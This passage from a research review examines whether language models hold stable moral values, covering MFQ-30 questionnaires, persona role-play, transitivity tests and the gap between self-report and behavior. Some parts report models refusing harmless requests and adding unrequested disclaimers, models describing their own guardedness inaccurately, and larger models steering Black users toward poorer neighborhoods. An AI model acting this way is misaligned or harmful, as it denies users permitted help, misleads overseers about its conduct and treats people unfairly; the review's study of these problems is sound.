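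These heads were not specific to morality. Their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for the others (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Disabling them removed about 23 percent of the models' preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28 percent on the others.

Yet the models could distinguish the categories. When asked to complete a phrase with what it "is a matter of," they favored the same category as human annotators 81 to 92 percent of the time. Liga and colleagues removed or altered the direction associated with moral words in eight smaller models, and in seven this weakened moral verdicts by just 2 to 11 percent.

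They also found that autoencoder features that seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally." When a phrase about the harvest after steady rain ended in "is morally," it activated these features almost as strongly as a moral phrase did. This shows how easily a feature's label can mislead, though Yu and colleagues chose their features differently, so theirs may not share this flaw.

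This result counts against the view that each foundation has a separate mechanism. It doesn't confirm dyadic morality either, because the model also uses the same heads to judge badly trimmed hedges, which have no obvious victim. The experiments covered short English phrases and models of up to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

### An experiment on harm and purity

Even if MFT is wrong about people, these studies show that models encode distinctions people make in moral language. These encodings could help detect what a text is about or adjust a model's answers. The word "foundation" would then name a category of text, without implying anything about innate intuitions.

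Researchers could test whether harm and purity contribute separately to a model's judgments by varying one at a time. Liga and colleagues' "twins" are a good template. In one pair, someone drives off without fastening a child's seatbelt in the first version and their own in the second, so only the potential victim changes.

To find a direction for harm, researchers could use pairs of acts such as spitting in soup before serving it to guests and spitting in soup before throwing it away. For purity, they could use pairs such as stirring one's own soup with a new spoon and stirring it with a brand-new toilet brush, which is disgusting but equally harmless. People would have to confirm that each pair differs only as intended. The researchers would then remove each direction and have the model rate how wrong new acts are.

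| Direction removed | If the model judges by harm alone | If purity counts separately |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Ratings fall for both care and purity violations | Ratings fall mainly for care violations |
| Purity | Ratings hardly change | Ratings fall mainly for purity violations |

Removing random directions for comparison would show how much of any change is specific to harm or purity. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that removing either the harm or the purity direction might have little effect if a model relies mostly on general mechanisms to make moral judgments.

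A clear result would settle how that model judges, but finding out which theory is right about people would still require experiments on them. People who condemn impure acts only because they perceive a victim may still write about purity, and a model trained on their writing could learn purity as a separate standard.

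## Do models give stable answers to moral questions?

Language models usually give almost the same answer when researchers repeat a moral question word for word. The answers change much more when a model plays a character. A model's choice between two wrongs can also flip when researchers swap the order of the options. Averaging over such choices can produce a neat ranking of moral values that the model seldom follows in any single set of choices.

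### One respondent or a population?

Researchers who put the same question to a language model a thousand times may have a thousand respondents or only one. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, call this a "measurement unit problem." A model learns from text by many people, so each run might resemble a different one of those people. Or the model might resemble a single average person whose answers vary slightly between runs.

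Factor analysis needs respondents who differ. If they all give the same answer to an item, its standard deviation is zero and its correlations with other items can't be calculated. At least some of the differences also have to come from the trait being measured.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that a model is neither an individual nor a population. Repeated runs share the same parameters and training history, so they aren't independent the way people are. If a model's care score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 1,000 runs, the standard error of its average is 0.2 / √1,000, or about 0.006. This measures the precision of the average under one prompt, but rewording the prompt could move the average by far more.

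It seems most sensible to count a model as one respondent when making a claim about its values. For its runs to count as different people, their answers would at least need to vary about as much as people's do.

### Samples made from runs, characters and models

In an early test, GPT-3.5's answers varied far less than people's. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, gave the model the MFQ-2 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make its answers as varied as possible, and compared its scores with those of 3,902 people from 19 countries. Depending on the foundation, the model's variance was 43 to 121 times smaller, so its standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller. The correlations among the foundations were also quite different from the human ones.

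Part of the gap in variance comes from pooling human data from 19 countries, since people within one country differ less. But that can hardly account for a factor of 43. Abdurahman and colleagues compare repeated runs of a model to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. If that comparison is right, there is little reason to expect the runs to show the correlations among foundations found in humans, because small random changes in one respondent's answers needn't follow the pattern of differences between people.

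Peereboom and colleagues tested the population view with personality questionnaires. They ran three GPT models 401 times each, varying the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and compared the models' answers with those of 365 British adults. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. On a questionnaire about six personality traits, the analysis of GPT-3.5 produced impossible correlations above 1, and the analysis of GPT-4 never reached a solution. When the researchers let the data determine the factors, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items.

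The six traits didn't fit the British respondents' answers well either, with a CFI of 0.75, about as low as the MFQ-30's in many samples. But in those answers, items mostly clustered with others about the same trait, while the clusters in the models' answers were largely arbitrary.

Another way to create variation is to assign personas. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had models complete a personality questionnaire as 100 different personas, described in sentences such as "I love to hike." Without personas or another source of variation, the answers varied too little to analyze. With them, none of the models reproduced the five personality factors found in people. But when a model plays an extravert and then an introvert, the correlations between its answers show what it has learned about how traits go together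 in people, which it could know perfectly without having a personality of its own.

The remaining option is to count each model as one respondent and test many models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models and a 300-item personality inventory. About half the items were reverse-worded, so that agreeing with them indicated less of a trait. They attributed 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models to a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Differences between models on the MFQ-30 could have the same cause, but the same calculation isn't possible there because the MFQ-30 has no reverse-worded items.

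Models differ in reproducible ways when the questions suit them. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once, and found five factors that were nearly identical in the two halves of the data. The strict confirmatory model fit badly, with a CFI of 0.53. With 25 respondents and 240 items, the factors are provisional, but they suggest that models may have stable tendencies even though questionnaires written for humans give arbitrary results.

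### Answering the MFQ-30 as a hundred characters

Davi Bastos Costa, Felippe Alves and Renato Vicente, in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much MFQ-30 answers change between runs and between personas. They had 15 models answer every item ten times as each of 100 personas.

Their first measure is moral robustness, R:

R = 1 / σ̄

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of a model's repeated answers to the same item while playing the same persona, averaged over all items and personas. The second measure is moral susceptibility, S. For each item, the researchers took the model's average answer for each persona and calculated the standard deviation of those 100 averages. They then averaged these standard deviations over the 30 items.

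Suppose a model answers one loyalty item as a retired soldier and as a traveling musician. The soldier's answers average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the musician's average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average standard deviation is 0.3, so R is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Both averages are one point from their midpoint of 3.5, so S is 1.0.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust model, with an R of about 108. The other Claude model came next, followed by the Gemini and GPT models. The Llama, DeepSeek and Grok models were the least robust, and DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast each had an R of about 3.3. The top model was about 33 times as robust as each of the bottom three.

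That ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is. On a scale from 0 to 5, answers typically varied by 0.009 points at an R of 108 and by 0.3 points at an R of 3.3. If the variation is independent across items, a six-item foundation score varies by only 0.3 / √6, or about 0.12 points, even in the least robust models. So random variation between runs is a minor problem for foundation scores.

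The temperature was also only 0.1, which suppresses variation. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio of these probabilities to the tenth power, so the probability of a 3 falls to about 0.02. The standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.13, and R rises from about 2 to nearly 8, even though the model is the same. The ranking of models may still hold, since Costa and colleagues tested five OpenAI models at a range of temperatures and their order did not change.

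Susceptibility varied much less, from 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini, though the paper elsewhere names Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model. Even the lowest value is more than twice the 0.3 points by which the least robust models varied between runs. Assigning a character therefore changes a model's answers far more than repeating the question does.

A model that plays a soldier should answer differently from one that plays a musician, so changing answers between personas isn't necessarily a fault. The study has no answers from real people like the personas, so it can't show whether the models played them well. It does show that a profile measured without a persona may not describe how the model answers in a product where the developer has given it one.

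The researchers infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training and susceptibility from the initial training on text. The first inference is plausible, since the model's family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). The second is weaker, because family still accounted for 54 percent of the variation in susceptibility. That share was not statistically significant with 15 models in six families, but this doesn't rule out a sizable family effect.

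### Can a model's choices form a ranking?

Wasson and colleagues approached stability differently, by asking whether a model's choices could come from any ranking of acts by how wrong they are. Such a ranking must be transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A judge who makes the first two comparisons but says that C is worse than A can't be following one.

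The researchers used seven kinds of wrong, which form 21 pairs: physical harm, emotional harm, and violations of fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and purity. They sorted the vignettes into six blocks by severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model. They read the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, rather than sampling answers.

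Transitivity is harder to define when a model may prefer A to B only 70 percent of the time. Wasson and colleagues therefore tested three models of choice.

- Under the weak utility model, there is a single ranking, and for every pair the model picks the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time.
- Under the high certainty model, it does so at least 90 percent of the time.
- Under the general random utility model, there are several rankings, and the model acts as if it drew one of them at random for each choice.

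A model whose choices come from a mixture of rankings can look inconsistent. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, and no single ranking fits these choices.

A model's choices can also pass the weak test when no mixture of rankings fits them. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, the ranking ABC passes the weak test. But every ranking in a mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, so the mixture would always choose A over C.

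The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

| Model | Single ranking, weakly | Single ranking, decisively | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Passing the weak test in 36 of 60 sets is much better than chance. A model that favored one side of each pair at random would pass only 0.24 percent of the time, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs are transitive. GPT-5.2 did well even by the decisive standard.

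The low score for mixtures is harder to interpret because the test is very strict when choices are nearly certain. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 98 percent of the time to fit any mixture, so it fails if it does so only 95 percent of the time. One of Llama 4's sets passed the decisive test but failed the mixture test. The pass rates don't show by how much the other sets failed.

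### Swapping the two options

Each of the five models judged the same 21 pairs in both orders for six blocks, which makes 30 comparisons. Swapping the order changed the ranking or the particular violations of transitivity in 26 of them, and in eight it changed whether the choices passed the weak test. In two of the four unchanged cases, the choices violated transitivity in the same way in both orders. In the other two, both from GPT-5.2, the model produced the same complete ranking in both orders.

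Some of the changes were small. In GPT-5.2's most severe block, only authority and purity swapped places. Other changes were drastic. The table below gives two of Grok's and Gemini's rankings, from worst to least bad.

| Model and block | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, block 1 | Liberty, physical harm, fairness, purity, emotional harm, authority, loyalty | Loyalty, emotional harm, authority, purity, fairness, physical harm, liberty |
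| Gemini, block 5 | Physical harm, purity, emotional harm, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty | Loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional harm, liberty, purity, physical harm |

In each case, the second ranking is the reverse of the first, except for one neighboring pair. A model could produce this by choosing according to position. If the researchers list the seven kinds of wrong in a fixed sequence and always show the earlier one as Situation 1, a model that always picks Situation 1 will produce a perfectly transitive ranking without considering either act. After the swap, it will produce the exact opposite ranking. Passing the weak test in one order is therefore poor evidence that a model weighs moral values.

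Wasson and colleagues make a similar point in terms of moral competence, which means producing appropriate moral outputs because of morally relevant considerations. They consider transitivity necessary but not sufficient for competence in weighing values against each other.

### How averaging creates a hierarchy

Researchers often average a model's choices before they rank its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the choices across all 12 sets, all five models except Llama 4 passed both the weak single-ranking test and the mixture test. Gemini passed the mixture test with the averaged choices even though it had failed that test in every individual set.

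Averaging can produce a ranking that isn't in the underlying data, as this invented example shows. Each figure is the probability that a model judges the first act worse.

| Choice | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty over impurity | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Impurity over disloyalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Cruelty over disloyalty | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Ranking, worst first | Cruelty, disloyalty, impurity | Impurity, cruelty, disloyalty | Cruelty, impurity, disloyalty |

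The model rates impurity the least bad of the three in the first set and the worst in the second. The average puts impurity in the middle, which matches neither set, but a researcher who saw only the averages would report a clear hierarchy.

Wasson and colleagues claim that the averaged rankings match no individual set. This holds for DeepSeek and Grok, and their table of rankings shows that it also holds for Gemini. It is wrong for GPT-5.2, the most consistent model. Its average ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders, so the average did describe some of its actual choices.

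Averaging over the two orders can also be useful because it cancels the effect of position. If a model picks cruelty as worse than impurity with probability 0.8 when cruelty comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average of 0.6 may indicate a mild preference. Averaging over blocks is riskier because it combines different acts. The published averages pool both orders and blocks. Researchers could instead average the two orders within each block and then check whether the six rankings agree.

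The four models' average rankings were also very similar. Random inconsistency wouldn't produce such agreement, but the choice of vignettes might. On the 0-to-4 scale, the human severity ratings that the researchers list average 3.15 for physical harm, 3.13 for purity, 3.00 for emotional harm, 2.97 for fairness, 2.65 for liberty, 2.50 for authority and 2.10 for loyalty across the six blocks. GPT-5.2's average ranking follows the same order, except that emotional harm and liberty are swapped. The apparent hierarchy of values may therefore largely reflect how bad these particular acts are. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that severity could affect the rankings, though not the tests of transitivity.

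### Several rankings at once

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of rankings often predicted models' new choices better than a single ranking. They gave seven open models pairs of characters from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, and asked which one to sacrifice. They varied the wording, the order and the labels. No single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies in the models' answers, even when they analyzed each wording and order separately.

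The effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people. Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts" that has absorbed the conflicting values of many authors.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture of rankings fits exactly. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking, and they allowed for some purely random choices. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting exactly.

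But a model that produces several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two American cities has more people, and found an effective number of 4.9 rankings for OLMo 3 7B and 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Competing moral values can't explain these results, because a city's population is a matter of fact. Whatever makes a model inconsistent about cities could also make it inconsistent about whom to save.

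Other studies have found more consistent choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted seven models' choices about religion, animals, countries and policy with an average accuracy of 94 percent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models break transitivity less often. The difficulty of the choices probably explains part of the difference. Wasson and colleagues matched vignettes roughly for severity, so many of their pairs were close calls, where a small influence such as position can change the answer. A model may consistently judge murder worse than littering but give inconsistent answers about whether cheating at cards is worse than missing a curfew.

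### Would people do any better?

People's moral judgments also shift with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether these effects are larger in models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) directly compares people and models on a different task, which varied the order of a man and a woman in the scenario. Among about 600 people, order had no significant effect and explained 0.2 percent of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain. It explained 12 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27 percent for GPT-4o.

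These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast between models and people. Abdurahman and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers vary little. A shift of a given size therefore makes up a larger share of the variation in a model's answers than in people's. Comparing how many points the answers shift on the rating scale would be fairer. Both models are also old.

The results of Wasson and colleagues also have limits. A model's first token may not match the answer it would give in a full reply. They had to switch reasoning off because they couldn't extract token probabilities after a model had deliberated. They also had to leave out Claude, which doesn't provide those probabilities. They used only one wording of the question and didn't check whether the models agree with people about which foundation each vignette violates.

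Reasoning might make the choices more consistent, which researchers could test by sampling full answers in both orders, but it may not fix the problem completely. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) covers 16 model configurations, seven of them with reasoning on, and uses ladders of seven statements that increase step by step. Claude Opus 4.6 put the steps in the intended order 98 percent of the time when it compared them directly, but when it compared each step with some other statement, its choices did not always follow that order.

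## Do questionnaire scores predict what a model does?

A language model's scores on a moral questionnaire have so far predicted little of its behavior. In the most direct test, models' MFQ-30 scores correlated weakly or negatively with the advice they gave on moral dilemmas. But people's scores don't predict much of their behavior either, and some of the dilemmas were odd measures of the foundations they were meant to represent.

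### How well moral values predict people's behavior

*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) compared the moral values of people in the Netherlands with their self-reported behavior. In the earlier studies it looked at, significant correlations between general moral values and specific behaviors went no higher than 0.2 to 0.3, which means the values accounted for at most 4 to 9 percent of the variation in behavior.

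Their own results were weaker. Two of their studies used six MFQ-30 items about care and fairness, and a third used twelve items from the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which is based on Curry's rival theory. The table gives standardized effects after controlling for age, gender and education.

| Behavior | People | Values measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent caring for others informally | 2,320 | Care and fairness | 0.03 |
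| Days on which they ate chicken | 2,379 | Care and fairness | 0.01 |
| Eating meat substitutes | 2,379 | Care and fairness | 0.07 |
| Social distancing during COVID-19 | 1,396 | Fairness (cooperation questionnaire) | 0.15 |

The effect of 0.15 was the largest of any general value. The four cooperation values together explained at most an extra 2.7 percent of the variation in how well people followed the COVID-19 rules.

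Questions about a specific subject predicted behavior better than general ones. Answers to six items about animal welfare had an effect of 0.23 on eating meat substitutes, and including them in the analysis reduced the effect of general care and fairness to 0.02.

Van den Berg and colleagues attribute the weak results to the number of steps between holding a value and acting on it. A person has to notice that the value is at stake, judge which action it favors, intend to take that action, and then carry it out. Each step depends on the situation. For example, a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to speed up a friend's permit, but he would save that friend first if the friend and a stranger were drowning.

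The last two steps can fail because of temptation or fatigue, which hardly matter for a chatbot giving advice, but the first two steps matter a great deal. A model may endorse fairness when a question names it, yet overlook it when giving advice because the user's message was about a software upgrade.

The study has limits. It didn't measure loyalty, authority or purity with the MFQ-30, and people reported their own behavior. Someone who eats less chicken may also be eating more pork. Single behaviors are hard to predict in any case. Suppose a value correlates at 0.15 with each of 20 different acts, and the acts correlate at 0.2 with one another. The value's correlation with the total is then

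(20 × 0.15) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2) = 0.31

If values work in models as they do in people, a test that combines dozens of a model's decisions should therefore find a stronger relationship than most of those in the table.

### Early evidence of "hypocrisy"

An early study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), compared models' answers to two questionnaires and did not observe behavior. The researchers gave the MFQ-30 and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They also tried Gemini Pro and LLAMA 2 but got no valid results from them.

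They called a model hypocritical if it endorsed a value in the abstract but didn't apply it to concrete cases. In their example, someone says that unfairness is highly relevant to right and wrong, then sees nothing wrong with copying a classmate's exam answers. Both models were reasonably consistent within each test but contradicted themselves between the two. (Jung and colleagues, whose own study is described below, summarize this as "reasonable validity but low reliability," which is nearly the reverse.)

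Nunes and colleagues say that most people, unlike the models, are not hypocrites. But people's own scores on the two tests are only modestly related. The tests also cover partly different content under the same labels, so a model could look hypocritical without contradicting itself.

Nunes and colleagues also set out to replicate the analysis that the vignettes' developers had run on human respondents. That analysis relies on differences between respondents, but repeated runs of one model differ very little.

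### Changing the wording and the order

In January 2024, researchers announced in a University of Mannheim press release, *Hidden morals and values in language based AI models*, that psychometric tests for people "can be transferred to AI models." One of them, Markus Strohmaier, later helped test that claim in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 models the MFQ-30 and questionnaires on sexism and racism. The models included versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors.

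They presented each item separately, in five runs per model. Then they reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, or replaced the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark, making only one of these changes at a time. For each change, they measured the share of answers that stayed exactly the same. The table gives the results on the MFQ-30 for six of the models.

| Model | Reworded items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
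|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

These rows include the highest and lowest figures of all 17 models for rewording (0.85 and 0.41) and for reversed options (0.72 and 0.40).

Rewording a sentence can change its meaning. For example, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential," which is easier to agree with. Jung and colleagues gave both versions to 150 Americans to see how much this matters, and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. On the MFQ-30, every model fell within the human range.

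That range was generous. It excluded only statistical outliers, so a model could pass while being less consistent than almost everyone. For example, if the middle half of people had kept between 50 and 70 percent of their answers, the lower limit would have been 20 percent (0.50 − 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.20).

Reversing the options shouldn't affect the answers, so the low figures in that column are more worrying. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97 percent of its answers when the punctuation changed but only 47 percent when the order of the options did, so the order clearly affected its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of its answers when a question mark differed and only slightly more when the options were reversed, so much of its inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs.

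Exact matching also counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 0 to 5. If three of a foundation's six answers each shift by one point in a random direction, the foundation's mean typically moves by only about 0.3 points. This can reorder models with similar scores but can't turn a low score into a high one.

### Correlations between questionnaires

Jung and colleagues then checked whether the tests correlated with one another as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models with higher authority scores agreed more with "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Models with higher fairness scores agreed less with hostile sexism (−0.37).

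All three correlations were in the predicted direction, and the researchers concluded that the expected relationships hold in models. But with 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant on the usual two-sided test, and none of the three does, even if we treat models from the same developer as independent.

Even strong correlations would have shown only that the questionnaires agree. A model trained to avoid offensive statements will reject both sexist and racist items, regardless of how it behaves when it isn't asked for its opinion.

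### Advice on 227 dilemmas

To measure behavior, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each assigned to one foundation. They took the dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. For authority and purity, they searched Reddit's advice forums for posts similar in meaning to MFQ-30 items, had GPT-4o turn the posts into short dilemmas, and filtered the results by hand.

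A model's care score on this task, for example, was the share of care dilemmas in which its advice favored the action the researchers had classified as caring. For each foundation, they correlated the models' scores on this task with their questionnaire scores. They excluded Centaur because it didn't follow the instructions well enough, which left 16 models.

For all five foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers call 0.37 weak and 0.43 moderate, so "weakly positive" presumably means below about 0.4. They concluded that the questionnaire has low behavioral validity in models and recommended tests closer to real use.

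They also contrast models with people, whose test scores they say are linked to behavior. The two human studies they cite there are about sexism and racism. For general moral values, the human correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 would themselves count as weak, so a weak positive correlation in models wouldn't clearly differ from human behavior, though a negative one would.

Sixteen models are also too few to measure a weak relationship. An observed correlation of 0.10 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.42 to 0.57. The results are evidence against a very strong link between scores and advice, but they can't show that scores predict less for models than for people.

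### What the dilemmas measured

Jung and colleagues published one example for each foundation. On a plausible reading of some examples, a model that puts weight on the foundation would give the "wrong" advice.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Example | Advice that earns the point | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | John's gentle dog has seriously injured a child | Put the dog down | Killing the dog is cruel |
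| Fairness | 43 | A software upgrade will make older products obsolete | Cancel the upgrade | Nobody is cheating anyone |
| Loyalty | 43 | A colleague is underperforming | Report the colleague | Reporting a teammate is disloyal |
| Authority | 60 | Julia's boss has kept an event secret from her colleagues | Say nothing | Openness is part of respecting the organization |
| Purity | 44 | A family friend refuses to shower regularly | Confront her | Her hygiene is her own business |

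The clearest problem involves the dog. One of the MFQ-30's care items states that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. A model that strongly agrees with this item and then urges John to spare his dog would gain care points on the questionnaire but lose them on the dilemma.

In the loyalty example, a model scores the point for being loyal to the team or the company. A model that stands by its colleague is also loyal, but to someone else. Liberals and conservatives differ in a similar way over which authority deserves obedience.

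Most of the purity items mention chastity, decency, unnatural acts and God, which have little to do with the friend's body odor. Someone who values chastity might avoid raising the smell with her out of politeness, and someone with no interest in purity might raise it because it is damaging the furniture. Whether someone confronts her probably depends as much on how blunt they are as on how much they value purity.

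GPT-4o decided whether each piece of advice favored the specified action, opposed it or was ambiguous. On 100 answers that two of the researchers had also labeled, it matched the human label 88 percent of the time. If the remaining errors were random and every answer were a yes or a no, a model whose true score is p would receive

0.88p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.12 + 0.76p

A real gap of 0.10 between two models would be measured as 0.076, but their order would usually stay the same. However, the errors were systematic. Most involved ambiguous advice, which apparently earned no points, so a model that tends to lay out both sides would score low on every foundation, whatever it valued.

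The models also gave very similar advice. Eleven of the 16 had purity scores between 0.49 and 0.52, a spread of little more than one dilemma out of 44. A single model's purity score typically varied by more than that from run to run. The researchers used a rank correlation, which gives near-ties as much weight as large differences. The purity ranking of those eleven models is close to arbitrary, so no questionnaire could have predicted it.

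### The questionnaire, the dilemmas or the theory

Before a questionnaire score can predict scored advice, the score has to reflect a value, the value has to influence the model's advice, and the dilemmas have to pick up that influence. If nothing else connects the score and the advice, the expected correlation is the product of the three links. With invented strengths of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, it is

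0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.17

Setting any one of these figures to zero makes the result zero, so a null result doesn't reveal which link failed.

The questionnaire could be at fault because its items are recognizable as moral questions. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive subjects trigger trained caution that requests for ordinary help do not. The dilemmas could be at fault for the reasons above. Or the theory could be wrong to treat each foundation as a disposition that carries over from one situation to another. Van den Berg and colleagues suspect that it is wrong about this in people.

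Questionnaire scores may fail to predict a model's advice partly because a dilemma involves at least two values. Suppose one model scores 4.5 on authority and 4.5 on fairness, and another scores 3.0 on authority and 1.5 on fairness. If Julia must choose between obeying her boss and treating her colleagues fairly, the second model may be more likely to recommend obedience, despite its lower authority score. Correlating authority scores alone with advice on authority dilemmas would miss this, but the difference between the two scores might predict the advice.

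The simplest way to narrow down the cause would be to give people the dilemmas too, since the 144 Americans answered only the questionnaires. If their MFQ-30 scores predicted the advice they gave, the dilemmas would be good enough and the problem would be in applying the questionnaire to models. If the scores didn't predict people's advice either, the most likely causes would be the dilemmas or the theory. Independent raters could then judge which foundation each dilemma involves, as they did for the vignettes. If the scores still didn't predict people's advice on dilemmas that passed this check, that would be stronger evidence against the theory.

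The sexism and racism tests did no better than the MFQ-30, which suggests that the failure isn't specific to moral foundations. Scores on both tests correlated negatively with the behavior they were supposed to predict. In the racism task, models recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and the larger models within a family tended to steer Black users toward poorer areas more strongly, despite their lower racism scores.

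That finding is worrying in itself, but it may have an explanation other than insincere answers. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, showed almost no racial gap, perhaps because it knows too little about San Antonio's neighborhoods to favor anyone. Larger models know more about cities and have probably also learned which questionnaire answers sound prejudiced.

The sexism measure has a simpler flaw. It counts stereotypically feminine words in reference letters, and its list includes "her" and "him" but not "his." A letter praising "her skill" therefore counts as more feminine than an otherwise identical letter praising "his skill." This raises every model's sexism score and could change the ranking if some models use more pronouns than others.

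### A questionnaire written for models

The gap between scores and behavior could arise because questionnaires for people ask about the wrong traits. Contreras tested this with the instrument he had built from things that models do. He put 300 items to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, and kept 100 items that measured five factors:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
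- deference (staying within the task and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and confident opinions)
- verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers)

By the usual internal standards, the questionnaire was excellent, with alphas of at least 0.93.

To measure behavior, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could bring out the five tendencies without requiring them. Each model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 responses. Three language models each rated every response except those from their own developer's models.

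The table shows the correlations across the 25 models. The last column gives the reliability of the human ratings, averaged for each model.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
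| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human raters and model judges agreed with each other much more closely, so the responses contained differences that a good questionnaire could have predicted.

The clearest example is guardedness, which human raters measured more reliably than any other factor. The models' descriptions of their own guardedness did not predict the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

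Verbosity is a partial exception. The human ratings of verbosity have a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at only about √0.31 = 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of that maximum, but its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

Besides the rating items, Contreras's questionnaire included short scenarios, each with four possible responses, to measure the same tendencies. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. This is a more basic failure than a mismatch between a model's answers and its behavior, because both formats ask the model to choose from a list of answers.

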